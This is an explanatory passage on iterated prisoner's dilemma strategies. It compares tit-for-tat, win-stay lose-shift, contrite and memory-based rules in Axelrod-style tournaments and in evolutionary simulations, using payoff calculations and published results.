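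Contrite players lose nothing to ALLD after the first round, because a constant defector is always in bad standing. Contrite TFT is also a best reply to itself whatever the payoffs, as long as the only mistakes are slips in carrying out a move. WSLS is a best reply to itself only if T + wP < R + wR. Teravainen (2003), in *Optimal Behavior of Contrite Tit-for-Tat Under Infinitesimal Rate of Error*, found that when slips are very rare, any machine with a finite number of states either earns less against contrite TFT than contrite TFT does or is equivalent to it.

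Unlike WSLS players, contrite players don't exploit unconditional cooperators. At an error rate of 0.01, an unconditional cooperator averages 2.96 against a contrite player, barely less than the 2.98 that contrite players average against each other. Sigmund points out that unconditional cooperators can therefore spread by chance in a contrite population, which eventually lets defectors invade.

Contrition works only if both players agree about who is at fault, and one misreading can end that agreement. Suppose both cooperate in round 3 but Ann thinks Ben defected.

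| Round | Ann | Ben | What Ann believes afterwards | What Ben believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | Ben is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 4 | D | C | Both are in good standing | Ann is in bad standing |
| 5 | C | D | Ben is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 6 | D | C | Both are in good standing | Ann is in bad standing |

Each player believes that their own defections are justified and the other's are not, so they take turns defecting, as two TFT players would, until another error occurs. WSLS and GTFT players recover from a misreading because they keep no record that could differ from their partner's.

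Contrite players also need their partner to be contrite. If Ann is contrite and Ben plays TFT, they recover from her slips. But if Ben slips, Ann punishes him, he copies her defection, and she treats that as a new offence.

Boerlijst and colleagues describe a second rule based on standing, called Remorse. Its players cooperate only if they are in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. After a slip, two Remorse players take three rounds to recover, including one round of mutual defection. Remorse is a best reply to itself when T + wP > R + wR, which is exactly when WSLS is not. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this condition holds for every w below 1. A misreading does even more damage than with contrite TFT, and leaves the pair with an average payoff of 1.75 until the next error.

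### Remembering more rounds

Players can also judge fault by looking further back. In 2017, Christian Hilbe and colleagues described a family of rules that do this, called *all-or-none* strategies. An all-or-none player cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. With k = 1 this is WSLS. If both players use k = 2, they respond to a mistake by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating.

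A deliberate defector now earns T once and P for k rounds, so the rule deters patient players if T + kP < (k + 1)R. In the donation game, this means b > 2c for k = 1 but only b > 1.5c for k = 2. An all-or-none player also cooperates with ALLD only once every k + 1 rounds. But each extra round of punishment lowers each player's score by two points after every mistake.

Boerlijst and colleagues propose a rule, Prudent Pavlov, that behaves like k = 2 without needing a two-round memory. Each player labels their own defections to track whether the pair has been through one round of mutual defection or two. Neither player has to judge the other's standing, so two players using the rule recover from both slips and misreadings.

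Yi and colleagues looked for a rule whose users would recover from mistakes when playing each other, never fall behind any partner in the long run, and exploit unconditional cooperators. No rule with one round of memory met all three conditions, and only four of the 65,536 deterministic rules with two rounds did. Just one of the four also let its users recover from simultaneous mistakes. Its users normally play TFT, but after a mistake of their own they switch to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of the partner's last move. They return to TFT once mutual cooperation resumes, or if the partner defects twice in a row while they cooperate.

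If Ann and Ben both use this rule and Ann defects by accident, play goes as follows:

| Round | Ann | Ben | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | D | C | Ann's mistake |
| 4 | D | D | Ann does the opposite of Ben's last move, and Ben copies hers |
| 5 | C | D | Ann does the opposite again, and Ben copies |
| 6 | C | C | Ben copies her cooperation |

Ann defects again after her mistake because, if she cooperated in round 4, she and Ben would start alternating defections. Her second defection leads to mutual defection, which she can end by cooperating twice, as any player can with a TFT partner. Ben can't trigger this sequence to exploit her, because it begins only when she errs. If one player misreads a move, the two also return to cooperation eventually, but this can take on the order of 1/ε rounds, where ε is the error rate. The rule therefore copes with misreadings only if they are much rarer than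 slips.

With a third round of memory, players can recover faster. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search all 2⁶⁴ deterministic rules that use three rounds of memory for *friendly rivals*. Two players who use the same friendly rival cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare, and a player who uses one never does worse than the partner in the long run, whatever rule the partner uses. They found about 7 trillion friendly rivals, or one rule in 2.6 million. About 4.3 trillion of these also let a player exploit unconditional cooperators. With a fifth of those 4.3 trillion, two players return to cooperation after a single retaliation.

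Murase and Baek single out CAPRI, short for cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. If Ben defects by mistake, Ann defects once, Ben accepts the punishment by cooperating, and both then cooperate. Contrite players follow the same sequence, but CAPRI players infer who was at fault from the last three rounds instead of recording each player's standing.

Remembering only two rounds would not be enough. Suppose Ben defects, Ann punishes him while he cooperates, and he then defects again while she cooperates. In the last two rounds, Ann has defected and then cooperated, while Ben has cooperated and then defected. She would see the same moves if she had defected by mistake and he had justly punished her. If she accepts his latest defection as punishment, he can exploit her repeatedly. If she also remembers the round before, she can see that he defected first.

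### Speed of recovery and losses to defectors

The table compares the rules at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Recovery times are averages for two players who use the same rule, at an error rate of 0.01. The last column ignores errors.

| Rule | Rounds from one mistaken defection to CC | Rounds from lasting mutual defection to CC | Average against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 150 | 200 | 1 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.67 |
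| WSLS | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All-or-none, k = 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Contrite TFT | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| TFT with anti-TFT | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| CAPRI | 2 | 51 | 1 |

Players who remember a fixed number of rounds have to trade off the last two columns. After enough mutual defection they remember nothing else, so they can't tell a partner who follows the same rule from one who always defects. If they cooperate, they lose a point to a defector each time. If they defect, two players with the same rule stay in mutual defection until one of them cooperates by accident. With TFT and anti-TFT, or with CAPRI, one such accident restores cooperation, but at an error rate of 0.01 it takes about 50 rounds on average to happen.

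Contrite players avoid the trade-off because a standing can carry information from any number of rounds ago. Sigmund notes that no rule based on a fixed number of past rounds can do this, because after a long run of mutual defection only the standings show who started it. But contrition works only as long as neither player misreads a move.

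## Which rule scores better in computer tournaments?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) won the two best-known computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 with programs that made no errors. In larger tournaments since then, neither TFT nor win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) has finished near the top, but TFT has finished ahead of WSLS where the published results separate them.

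### Axelrod's two tournaments

In Axelrod's tournaments, each program played a match against every other program, and the one with the highest average payoff won. The first tournament had 14 entries. Each also played a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and every match lasted 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat came first.

The second tournament had 63 entries and the same payoffs. The entrants knew that TFT had won the first but not how long the matches would last, so they could not plan to defect at the end. Axelrod announced that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. In practice he drew five lengths at random in advance and used them for every pair. TFT came first again. Axelrod put this down to five properties: a TFT player retaliates, forgives, never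 defects first, doesn't try to outscore the partner, and is easy to understand.

The programs made no errors, so TFT's trouble with mistakes could not affect its scores. TFT earned 3 points per round from every program that never defects first, and WSLS would have earned the same. If each move had gone wrong with probability 0.01, two TFT players would have made about 15 mistakes over the five matches of the second tournament. By the formula for a TFT pair, they would have averaged about 2.50 points per round instead of 3, while two WSLS players would have averaged 2.95.

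TFT could still get stuck with entries that defected on purpose. Johann Joss's program in the first tournament copied its partner's last move, except that it answered one cooperation in ten with a defection. The first such defection against TFT makes the two players take turns defecting, and the second makes both defect for the rest of the match. They reach mutual defection after about 29 rounds on average, and TFT earns only 1.23 per round over a 200-round match. TFT still won the tournament because it earned close to 3 per round with most of the other programs.

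### Running the second tournament again

Axelrod's code for the first tournament has not survived. Programmers have used descriptions of the entries to rewrite them for Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies and tournament software. The library's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* reports that TFT typically does not win the recreated tournament, possibly because the rewritten entries differ from the originals. It came fourth in one run.

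The Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made small changes so it would run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. They used Axelrod's match lengths and calculated the one he had left out, 156 rounds, from the reported average. The results vary between runs because some programs make random choices.

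TFT won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry (function name k42r) won 31%, and seven other programs shared the rest. The average scores were close, at 2.878 for TFT and 2.861 for k42r. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, and with different random numbers he could easily have had a different winner.

Most of the other entries finished within three places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and fixed a bug in its code, which did not reset the count of the opponent's cooperations at the start of a new match. They could not tell whether the bug had affected Axelrod's results.

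Borufsen's program normally plays much like TFT, but it has one mechanism for recovering from mutual defection and another for escaping alternation, the two patterns in which a pair of TFT players can get stuck. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time. These additions brought little benefit in a tournament without errors, where programs cooperated in 75% of all moves and the best ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other.

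WSLS was not one of the 63 entries, but Knight and colleagues later added each of the library's 209 other strategies, including WSLS, to the tournament in turn. An original entry won every time, and it was TFT in 85% of cases. So WSLS would not have won Axelrod's second tournament if someone had entered it. TFT also won 72% of the tournaments with two added strategies, 61% with three and 75% with four.

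### Adding errors

When Knight and colleagues ran the 63 entries with programs making mistakes at a rate of 0.01, the average cooperation rate fell from 0.75 to 0.65. TFT lost first place and finished behind k42r, now tenth. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves and TFT in 70%. The researchers point out that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known there would be errors.

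In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod had already compared three ways of coping with errors in carrying out a move: generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), contrite tit-for-tat and WSLS, which they called Pavlov. They used tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis. GTFT did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They concluded that WSLS was not robust.

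Contrite TFT might have done worse if the players had also misread each other's moves, since a misreading can leave two contrite players taking turns to defect.

### Larger tournaments

Knight and colleagues also combined the 63 original entries with the library's other strategies, for a total of 272 strategies. Without errors, eleven of the top sixteen were strategies that researchers had trained by computer. The winner, with an average of 2.802, looks up its move in a table based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Omega TFT, a version of TFT designed to break out of alternation, came third with 2.786. The best original entry, k42r, came sixteenth with 2.735. Original entries ranked as high as fifth at an error rate of 0.01 and third at 0.05, so some programs from around 1980 perform well even with errors that their authors had not expected.

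Most of the trained strategies come from Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They took general types of strategy, such as lookup tables or small neural networks, and repeatedly adjusted them to score well against a large collection of opponents. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match.

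Without errors, trained strategies took the first eleven places, and the best of them averaged 2.955. TFT did not win any of the 50,000 tournaments. At an error rate of 0.05, the winner was DBS, which Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau had designed to cope with errors, with an average of 2.573. Neither TFT nor WSLS was among the top fifteen in either version.

### Where win-stay, lose-shift finished

WSLS got its best result in a small tournament, which Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012 with 19 strategies. They were testing *zero-determinant* strategies, which let a player impose a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, WSLS came seventh on average score, one place ahead of a player who chose at random, and grim trigger came tenth. ZDGTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy, won. GTFT came second,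 and third was tit-for-two-tats, whose players retaliate only after two defections in a row.

Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's 63 entries, which allows a direct comparison of tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat came fourth with a score of 2.812. Win-stay, lose-shift finished outside the top fifteen, so it scored no more than 2.745.

In another tournament, published by Axelrod-Python, more than 225 strategies played matches without errors. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted ten rounds on average. TFT came 82nd with a median score of 2.671, and WSLS was not in the top hundred. Constant defection came ninth, because in such short matches a defector often keeps what it gains in the opening rounds. CAPRI came 39th and contrite TFT 85th.

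In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 11,400 trials, each with a random selection of 3 to 195 strategies, to avoid relying on any one set of opponents. In every trial the same strategies played four tournaments: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with errors, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both errors and random endings. The researchers ranked each strategy by its median position relative to the number of entrants. Their main results for errors and random endings exclude tournaments in which the probability of either was above 0.1.

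No strategy did well in all four types of tournament. Neither TFT nor WSLS reached the top fifteen in any of them.

| Tournament | Errors | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's 63 entries plus Stewart and Plotkin's | None | 4th, 2.812 | Below 15th, at most 2.745 |
| More than 225 strategies, short matches | None | 82nd, 2.671 | Below 100th, at most 2.67 |
| 176 strategies (Harper and colleagues) | None | Below 15th, at most 2.84 | Below 15th, at most 2.84 |
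| 176 strategies (Harper and colleagues) | 5% | Below 15th, at most 2.34 | Below 15th, at most 2.34 |
| 272 strategies (Knight and colleagues) | None | Below 16th, at most 2.74 | Below 16th, at most 2.74 |

TFT finished ahead of WSLS in the first two tournaments in the table, neither of which had errors. We would expect TFT to do well without errors, because two TFT players never have to recover from a mistake.

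### Why good recovery earns so little

In a tournament, each entry plays its own copy only once, so with 63 entries that match counts for 1/63 of its average score. When errors are rare and matches are long, two WSLS players average 3 and two TFT players average 2.25. The 0.75 difference adds 0.75/63, or about 0.012, to WSLS's average score. Against a player who always defects (ALLD), WSLS earns 0.5 less than TFT, which lowers its average by about 0.008. Two such opponents are enough to cancel the gain from recovering with its own copy.

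The other matches then decide which of the two does better. WSLS earns 1 point more than TFT against an unconditional cooperator (ALLC), and the same as TFT against a TFT player. So if a field contains only these four rules, WSLS outscores TFT when

(share of ALLC) + 0.75 × (share of WSLS) > 0.5 × (share of ALLD).

The table applies the same long-run payoffs to four small tournaments, in which every entry plays all the others and its own copy.

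| Entries | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1.88 | **2.50** | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| ALLC, TFT, WSLS | 2.50 | – | 2.50 | **3.08** |
| ALLD, TFT, WSLS | – | 1.67 | 1.83 | **1.92** |
| Three ALLD, one TFT, one WSLS | – | 1.40 | **1.50** | 1.35 |

Three different rules win, although the payoffs between any two rules stay the same. The match against a copy can also matter a lot when there are few entries. Without those matches in the third tournament, ALLD would average 2, TFT 1.63 and WSLS 1.38, so WSLS would drop from first place to last. Glynatsi and colleagues left out such matches, which removes the one in which WSLS does best.

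If programs make no errors, WSLS loses even its small advantage, because the two rules can score differently only against players who defect first, as in these averages over 200 rounds:

| Partner | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Any player who never defects first | 3 | 3 |
| Chooses at random | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| ALLD | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Joss's program | 1.23 | 1.95 |

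Against suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, TFT alternates between cooperating and defecting, and WSLS cycles through CD, DC and DD. Joss's program is the only partner in the table against which WSLS does better than TFT. TFT ends up in permanent mutual defection with it, while WSLS cooperates after each mutual defection and then gets the payoff of 5 when Joss's program copies that cooperation. How WSLS places in a tournament without errors therefore depends on which kinds of defectors enter.

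A strategy trained by Harper and colleagues shows how little a tournament rewards recovery between copies. Like WSLS, it uses only the last round, and its four probabilities of cooperating are (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). It came tenth of 176 without errors, with an average of 2.901, and the researchers report that it did better than WSLS. The two rules agree after CC and after DC, but after mutual defection the trained strategy cooperates only 12% of the time. Two copies of it would need about 99 rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, while two WSLS players would need one. Cooperating so rarely after mutual defection limits its losses to ALLD, against which it would average 0.80, compared with 0.5 for WSLS.

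Glynatsi and colleagues also found that the more often a strategy cooperated after mutual defection, the worse it tended to rank. The correlation was 0.41 in tournaments without errors or random endings, and 0.55 in those with errors. This doesn't prove that trying to recover is a mistake, because strategies that cooperate almost regardless of what the partner does also cooperate after mutual defection, and they rank badly for other reasons. Some winners did try to recover, including one that cooperated after 80% of mutual defections in a tournament the researchers use as an example.

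A strategy like that can use more of the history than WSLS can. With a longer memory, a player can offer cooperation to a partner who has returned it before and stop offering it to one who never has. Harper and colleagues found that the best trained strategies never defected first, cooperated with other strong strategies, and quickly learned to retaliate against weak ones.

### What the rankings measure

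A tournament score is an average over opponents, so it depends largely on which opponents are included. Axelrod found that he could predict a program's overall score in the second tournament almost perfectly from its scores against five entries. Knight and colleagues repeated this analysis with their own data, and the same five entries explained 96% of the variation in scores. The second tournament's field also suited TFT unusually well, because many entrants knew about its earlier success and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

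Rankings also depend on whether strategies are judged by matches won or by average score. TFT would do badly by matches won, because in a match without errors it never finishes ahead of its opponent. In the tournament that Harper and colleagues ran without errors, ALLD beat about 162 of its 175 opponents but was not among the top fifteen by average score. The strategy with the highest average score beat only about 48. In Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, WSLS ranked 13th by matches won and 7th by average score, while a strategy designed to extort its opponents ranked 2nd by matches won and 18th by average score.

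Rapoport and colleagues reanalysed data from Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that TFT's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for success and the payoffs. The payoffs also affect WSLS, which earns half a point less per round than TFT against a constant defector at the usual values. If S were −1 instead of 0, the gap would be a full point per round, and WSLS would fall further behind TFT with each constant defector in the field.

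## Which rule spreads when strategies evolve?

When players copy successful rules and sometimes make mistakes, win-stay, lose-shift usually takes over if the benefit of cooperation is at least two or three times its cost. If the benefit is smaller, most players end up always defecting. Tit-for-tat rarely stays common for long, but in several models, a population of defectors becomes cooperative only because a few tit-for-tat players appear.

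WSLS is at a disadvantage in tournaments because each entry plays its own copy only once. Evolution removes this disadvantage, because a rule that scores well becomes more common and so meets itself more often.

### How the simulations work

Every player in the population has a rule and plays the repeated game with the others. Rules that earn more become more common, either because their users have more offspring or because other players imitate them. Occasionally a player switches to a new rule at random, which is called a mutation.

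In a very large population, chance has little effect on how a rule spreads. A rule's share in the next generation is its current share times its payoff, divided by the population's average payoff. Suppose half the players use TFT and half ALLD, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very rare mistakes. TFT players earn 2.25 from each other and 1 from defectors, an average of 1.625, while defectors average 1. TFT's share rises from 50% to 62% in one generation and to 74% in the next.

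In a small population, luck also affects which rule spreads. In the Moran process, a common model, one player reproduces at each step and the copy replaces a random member of the population. The chance of reproducing is proportional to the player's payoff plus a constant. If the constant is large, payoffs make little difference, which theorists call *weak selection*. A newcomer whose rule earns the same as everyone else's has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players, so researchers check whether a rule's chance is above or below 1/N.

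Many studies also assume that mutations are extremely rare. Almost everyone then uses the same rule most of the time, and each new rule either takes over or dies out before the next one appears (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023, *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*). An explicit formula gives a new rule's chance of taking over, which saves a great deal of computing.

### Tit-for-tat opens the way for a more generous rule

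Axelrod ran an early simulation of this kind with the entries to his second tournament. Programs that scored well got more copies in the next round, and TFT was the most common after a thousand rounds. The programs made no errors, and no new programs could enter.

In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund used reactive rules, which cooperate with a probability that depends only on the partner's last move. According to Brembs's *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (1996), they drew 99 rules at random and added one close to TFT, which cooperated with probability 0.99 after the partner cooperated and 0.01 after the partner defected. Each of the 100 rules started with 1% of the population.

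Rules close to ALLD spread first by exploiting players who forgave too much. After about 100 generations, few such players remained, and the defectors mostly earned 1 from each other. The surviving TFT players earned about as much against defectors as the defectors did, and far more against each other, so they multiplied. By about generation 300, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) had replaced them.

According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, Nowak and Sigmund found the role of TFT by accident. Their first runs all ended in cooperation, but Nowak then discovered that his home-made random number generator had been producing too many rules like TFT. With a proper generator, ALLD won every time, and they took two weeks to notice that starting with 1% of TFT players reversed the result.

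Comparing payoffs at an error rate of 0.01 shows why 1% might be enough. Among defectors, a TFT player earns 1.02 per round and the defectors earn 1.03. But TFT players earn 2.25 from each other, so TFT does better than ALLD once it makes up about 0.8% of the population. GTFT players who forgive a third of defections lose more to defectors, and they would need a share of about 36% to do better than ALLD. Once TFT is common, however, a GTFT player earns 2.92 per round from TFT players, who earn only 2.25 from each other.

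Sigmund compared TFT players to a police force: "it's good to have police but not to be police".

GTFT's victory lasted because no new rules could enter. At an error rate of 0.01, a player who always cooperates (ALLC) earns within 0.0001 per round of what GTFT players earn from each other. Selection between the two is very weak, so ALLC's share can rise by chance (*drift*). Once that share passes about 24%, a newcomer who always defects earns more than the cooperators do.

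### Win-stay, lose-shift in the 1993 simulations

A year later, Nowak and Sigmund let players respond to their own last move as well as the partner's. They ran 40 simulations with these memory-one rules, each starting with a population that chose at random after every outcome. About once every 100 generations, they introduced a few players with a new rule, drawing at random its probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes. They dropped rules whose share of the population fell below 0.1%. The run they published as an example lasted 10 million generations and included about 100,000 new rules.

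In that run, a rule close to ALLD dominated until a TFT-like rule spread around generation 92,000. GTFT soon replaced it. More forgiving rules then drifted in, defectors returned, and a rule close to grim trigger took over. TFT spread again, but this time a rule close to WSLS replaced it and lasted to the end of the run.

According to Brembs, WSLS-like rules won in more than 80% of the simulations, and GTFT won in the rest.

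The winning rule in the example was (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946). It cooperates after mutual defection 94.6% of the time, which is low enough to deter defection at the usual payoffs. Two players using it average 2.994 per round, while a player who always defects (ALLD) averages about 2.94 against it. Brembs notes that even a rule that cooperates after mutual defection 99.5% of the time can resist ALLD.

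In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund attribute the success of win-stay, lose-shift to two advantages over tit-for-tat. Players who use it correct occasional mistakes, and they exploit unconditional cooperators. They explain that this exploitation keeps unconditional cooperators from accumulating in the population and letting defectors in.

The earlier payoffs show how strong this protection is. When mistakes are rare and games are very long, WSLS players earn 3 from each other and 4 from ALLC players, while ALLC players earn 1.5 from WSLS players and 3 from each other. WSLS therefore earns more than ALLC however many players use each rule, and ALLC dies out instead of drifting. But in short games with few errors, the two rules earn almost the same, so ALLC could drift into a WSLS population as it does into GTFT.

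### Four rules in a finite population

Simulations with random rules are hard to analyse because many things change at once, so Imhof and colleagues studied only ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS, for which they could prove results. They used the Moran process with an infinitely repeated donation game, rare mistakes and very rare mutations. They say the process *selects* a rule if the population spends nearly all its time using that rule as the population becomes very large.

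| Rules available | Rule that the process selects |
|---|---|
| ALLD and TFT | TFT, whenever b > c |
| ALLD, TFT and ALLC | ALLD |
| ALLD and WSLS, with or without ALLC | WSLS if b > 3c and selection is weak enough; ALLD if b < 3c |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC and WSLS | WSLS if b > 2c; ALLD if b < 2c |

When the only strategies are ALLD and TFT, a small group of TFT players is enough for TFT to spread, because two TFT players earn (b − c)/2 from each other and every other pairing yields a payoff close to zero. Defection can spread again only if defectors become almost the whole population.

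In a TFT population, a single player who always cooperates (ALLC) earns more than the others, because two TFT players get stuck in retaliation after mistakes. Once ALLC has taken over, a single player who always defects (ALLD) earns more than the others. The chance that each of these newcomers takes over stays above some fixed level however large the population is. But a single TFT player among defectors earns slightly less than they do, so TFT can spread only if chance first produces a small group of TFT players. The probability of this falls exponentially as the population grows, so a very large population consists of ALLD players nearly all the time.

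### Where the thresholds of 3 and 2 come from

To find the threshold without TFT, we need only the payoffs of WSLS and ALLD. When mistakes are very rare, the averages per round are:

| | Against WSLS | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **WSLS** | b − c | −c/2 |
| **ALLD** | b/2 | 0 |

A WSLS player cooperates with a constant defector every second round, which explains the entries with a 2 in them. Suppose a share x of the population uses WSLS. A WSLS player averages x(b − c) − (1 − x)c/2, and a defector averages xb/2. WSLS earns more when

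x > c/(b − c).

Above this share, WSLS tends to spread further, and below it, ALLD does. The population can switch from one rule to the other only if chance carries it past this point.

At b = 3c, the tipping point is one half, and the two rules are equally hard to replace. At b = 4c, WSLS spreads once it exceeds a third of the population, so a population of defectors becomes WSLS more easily than the reverse. At b = 2.5c, WSLS must exceed two thirds, so the reverse is easier.

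This reasoning assumes weak selection. Under strong selection, the critical ratio rises to about 3.6. Near ALLD, everyone's payoff is close to zero, so a WSLS player's loss of c/2 is large relative to the others' fitness. This makes it harder for WSLS to start spreading than the tipping point alone would imply.

A population can leave defection more easily when TFT is present. At b = 2.5c and an error rate of 0.01, TFT needs a share of about 1.4% to earn more than ALLD, while WSLS needs two thirds. Once TFT is common, WSLS can spread easily, because WSLS players earn as much against TFT as TFT players do, and twice as much against each other. Some populations may instead drift from TFT to ALLC and fall back to ALLD, but TFT can then spread again.

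A WSLS population rarely falls back. At b = 2.5c, defectors would have to make up a third of the population before they earned more than WSLS players, and TFT cannot help them because a TFT player among WSLS players earns only half of what the others do. Whether WSLS lasts therefore depends on whether it can resist a few defectors. It can if b − c > b/2, or b > 2c, which is also the condition that made WSLS a best reply to itself. When b < 2c, ALLD earns more than WSLS whatever the mix.

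Imhof and colleagues therefore call TFT a catalyst for cooperation. The process never selects it when all four rules are available, but without it WSLS needs a benefit of at least three times the cost to be selected.

Their results also show that, with all four rules available, the process selects WSLS if R is greater than (T + P)/2 and the average of T, R, P and S is greater than P. Payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 meet both conditions. If T is 5 instead, R equals (T + P)/2, which is the boundary of the first condition.

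### Adding generous tit-for-tat

Imhof and colleagues could not prove results for five rules, so they calculated them numerically for a population of 10,000 with c = 1. The table shows the most common rules and the share of time the population spent on each.

| Rules available | b = 1.5 | b = 2 | b = 2.5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four rules only | ALLD 97% | ALLD 92% | WSLS 97% | WSLS 100% |
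| Plus GTFT with q = 1/10 | GTFT 63%, ALLD 36% | GTFT 67%, ALLD 30% | WSLS 94% | WSLS 100% |
| Plus GTFT with q = 1/3 | ALLD 95% | GTFT 49%, ALLD 46% | WSLS 93% | WSLS 100% |
| Plus GTFT with q = 1/2 | ALLD 98% | ALLD 89% | WSLS 96% | WSLS 100% |

GTFT forgives a defection with probability q. It matters mainly when b is at most 2, where WSLS cannot resist defectors. GTFT does best when q is lowest.

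A calculation like the one for WSLS explains most of this. GTFT players earn more than defectors once their share of the population passes cq/((b − c)(1 − q)). At b = 2, this threshold is 11% for q = 1/10, 50% for q = 1/3 and 100% for q = 1/2. As the threshold rises, the GTFT share in the table falls from 67% to 49% to 6%.

At b = 2.5, GTFT with q = 1/10 needs only 7% of the population to spread against ALLD, but the population uses it just 2% of the time. Cooperation starts easily through GTFT but is also easily lost, because ALLC can drift in. ALLC can't drift into a WSLS population in this way, so the population stays at WSLS much longer.

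### All sixteen deterministic rules

With only four or five rules, the result could depend on which ones the researchers chose. In a second 1993 paper, Nowak and Sigmund simulated all sixteen deterministic memory-one rules in a very large population, adding a small number of players with each rule in every generation.

Brembs reports that when the trickle was about 0.0004, the rules replaced each other in irregular cycles. Whenever TFT became common, WSLS and a more forgiving rule, (1, 0, 1, 1), replaced it. Next, (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection, replaced those two. ALLD and grim trigger then replaced (0, 0, 0, 1), and TFT replaced them in turn. Only ALLD and grim trigger were evolutionarily stable.

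WSLS does not last here because, with the usual payoffs, a player using (0, 0, 0, 1) earns as much against WSLS as two WSLS players each earn together when they make no mistakes. The (0, 0, 0, 1) player cycles through mutual cooperation, exploiting WSLS, and mutual defection, which earns it an average of (3 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3 per round.

Baek and colleagues later varied the cost in a donation game with b = 1, a population of 100 and an error rate of 0.01. They first allowed only the four deterministic reactive rules. The population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back, and in one example it spent 61.9% of its time at ALLD. TFT had a 1.3% chance of taking over an ALLD population, barely above the 1% expected by chance. ALLD was the most common rule at every cost.

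When all sixteen rules competed, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) was the most common if the cost of cooperation was low. In one low-cost example, WSLS accounted for 26.0% of the time and always defect (ALLD) for 10.9%. At a higher cost, ALLD accounted for 26.6% and WSLS for 7.8%. When selection was strong and the cost was low, WSLS reached almost 100%.

For weak selection, Baek and colleagues worked out the exact cost at which the lead changes. They gave each rule a score based on how much more it earns than each of the others, counting both payoffs against itself and payoffs against the other rule. With very rare errors, the score is (151 − 89c)/240 for WSLS and c for ALLD. WSLS therefore leads when

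c < 151/329 ≈ 0.46,

or when the benefit is more than about 2.2 times the cost. Under weak selection, this lead can be small, since each of the sixteen rules then has a share close to one sixteenth.

### Why softer versions of win-stay, lose-shift do not last

When c is above b/2, defectors can exploit WSLS, but they can't necessarily exploit a softened version, (1, 0, 0, x), whose players cooperate after mutual defection only with probability x. Baek and colleagues found that softened WSLS still usually fails to preserve cooperation at these high costs, because slightly less cautious versions of the rule replace it.

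If b = 1 and c = 0.6, a player who always defects (ALLD) earns x/(1 + x) per round against softened WSLS. This is less than the 0.4 from mutual cooperation as long as x is below 2/3, so a rule with x = 0.5 is safe from defectors. But two players with x = 0.5 need six rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, while two players with x = 0.6 need about four. The rule with x = 0.6 therefore earns more after mistakes and spreads. A rule with x = 0.7 then spreads for the same reason, but because its x is above 2/3, ALLD can take over.

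Random mutation makes this worse because it often produces rules with intermediate probabilities that recover slowly or fail to deter defection. Among memory-one rules with any probabilities, a variant of WSLS was the most favoured under weak selection only up to a cost of about 0.45, almost the same limit as before. Generous reactive rules were the most favoured only up to about 0.25.

At intermediate costs, the most favoured rule was (0, 1, 0, 0), whose players cooperate only after a round in which they cooperated and the partner defected. Two such players earn a quarter of the payoff from full cooperation, because an accidental cooperation can start a long period in which one player keeps helping the other. ALLD would earn more against them, but a random mutation almost never produces ALLD, and most random rules earn no more against (0, 1, 0, 0) than against ALLD.

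Baek and colleagues also tried drawing the cooperation probabilities of new rules mostly from near 0 and 1. With an error rate of 0.01, this raised cooperation only slightly. When they also lowered the error rate to 0.0001, cooperation increased much more, especially at intermediate costs.

### Longer memory and more errors

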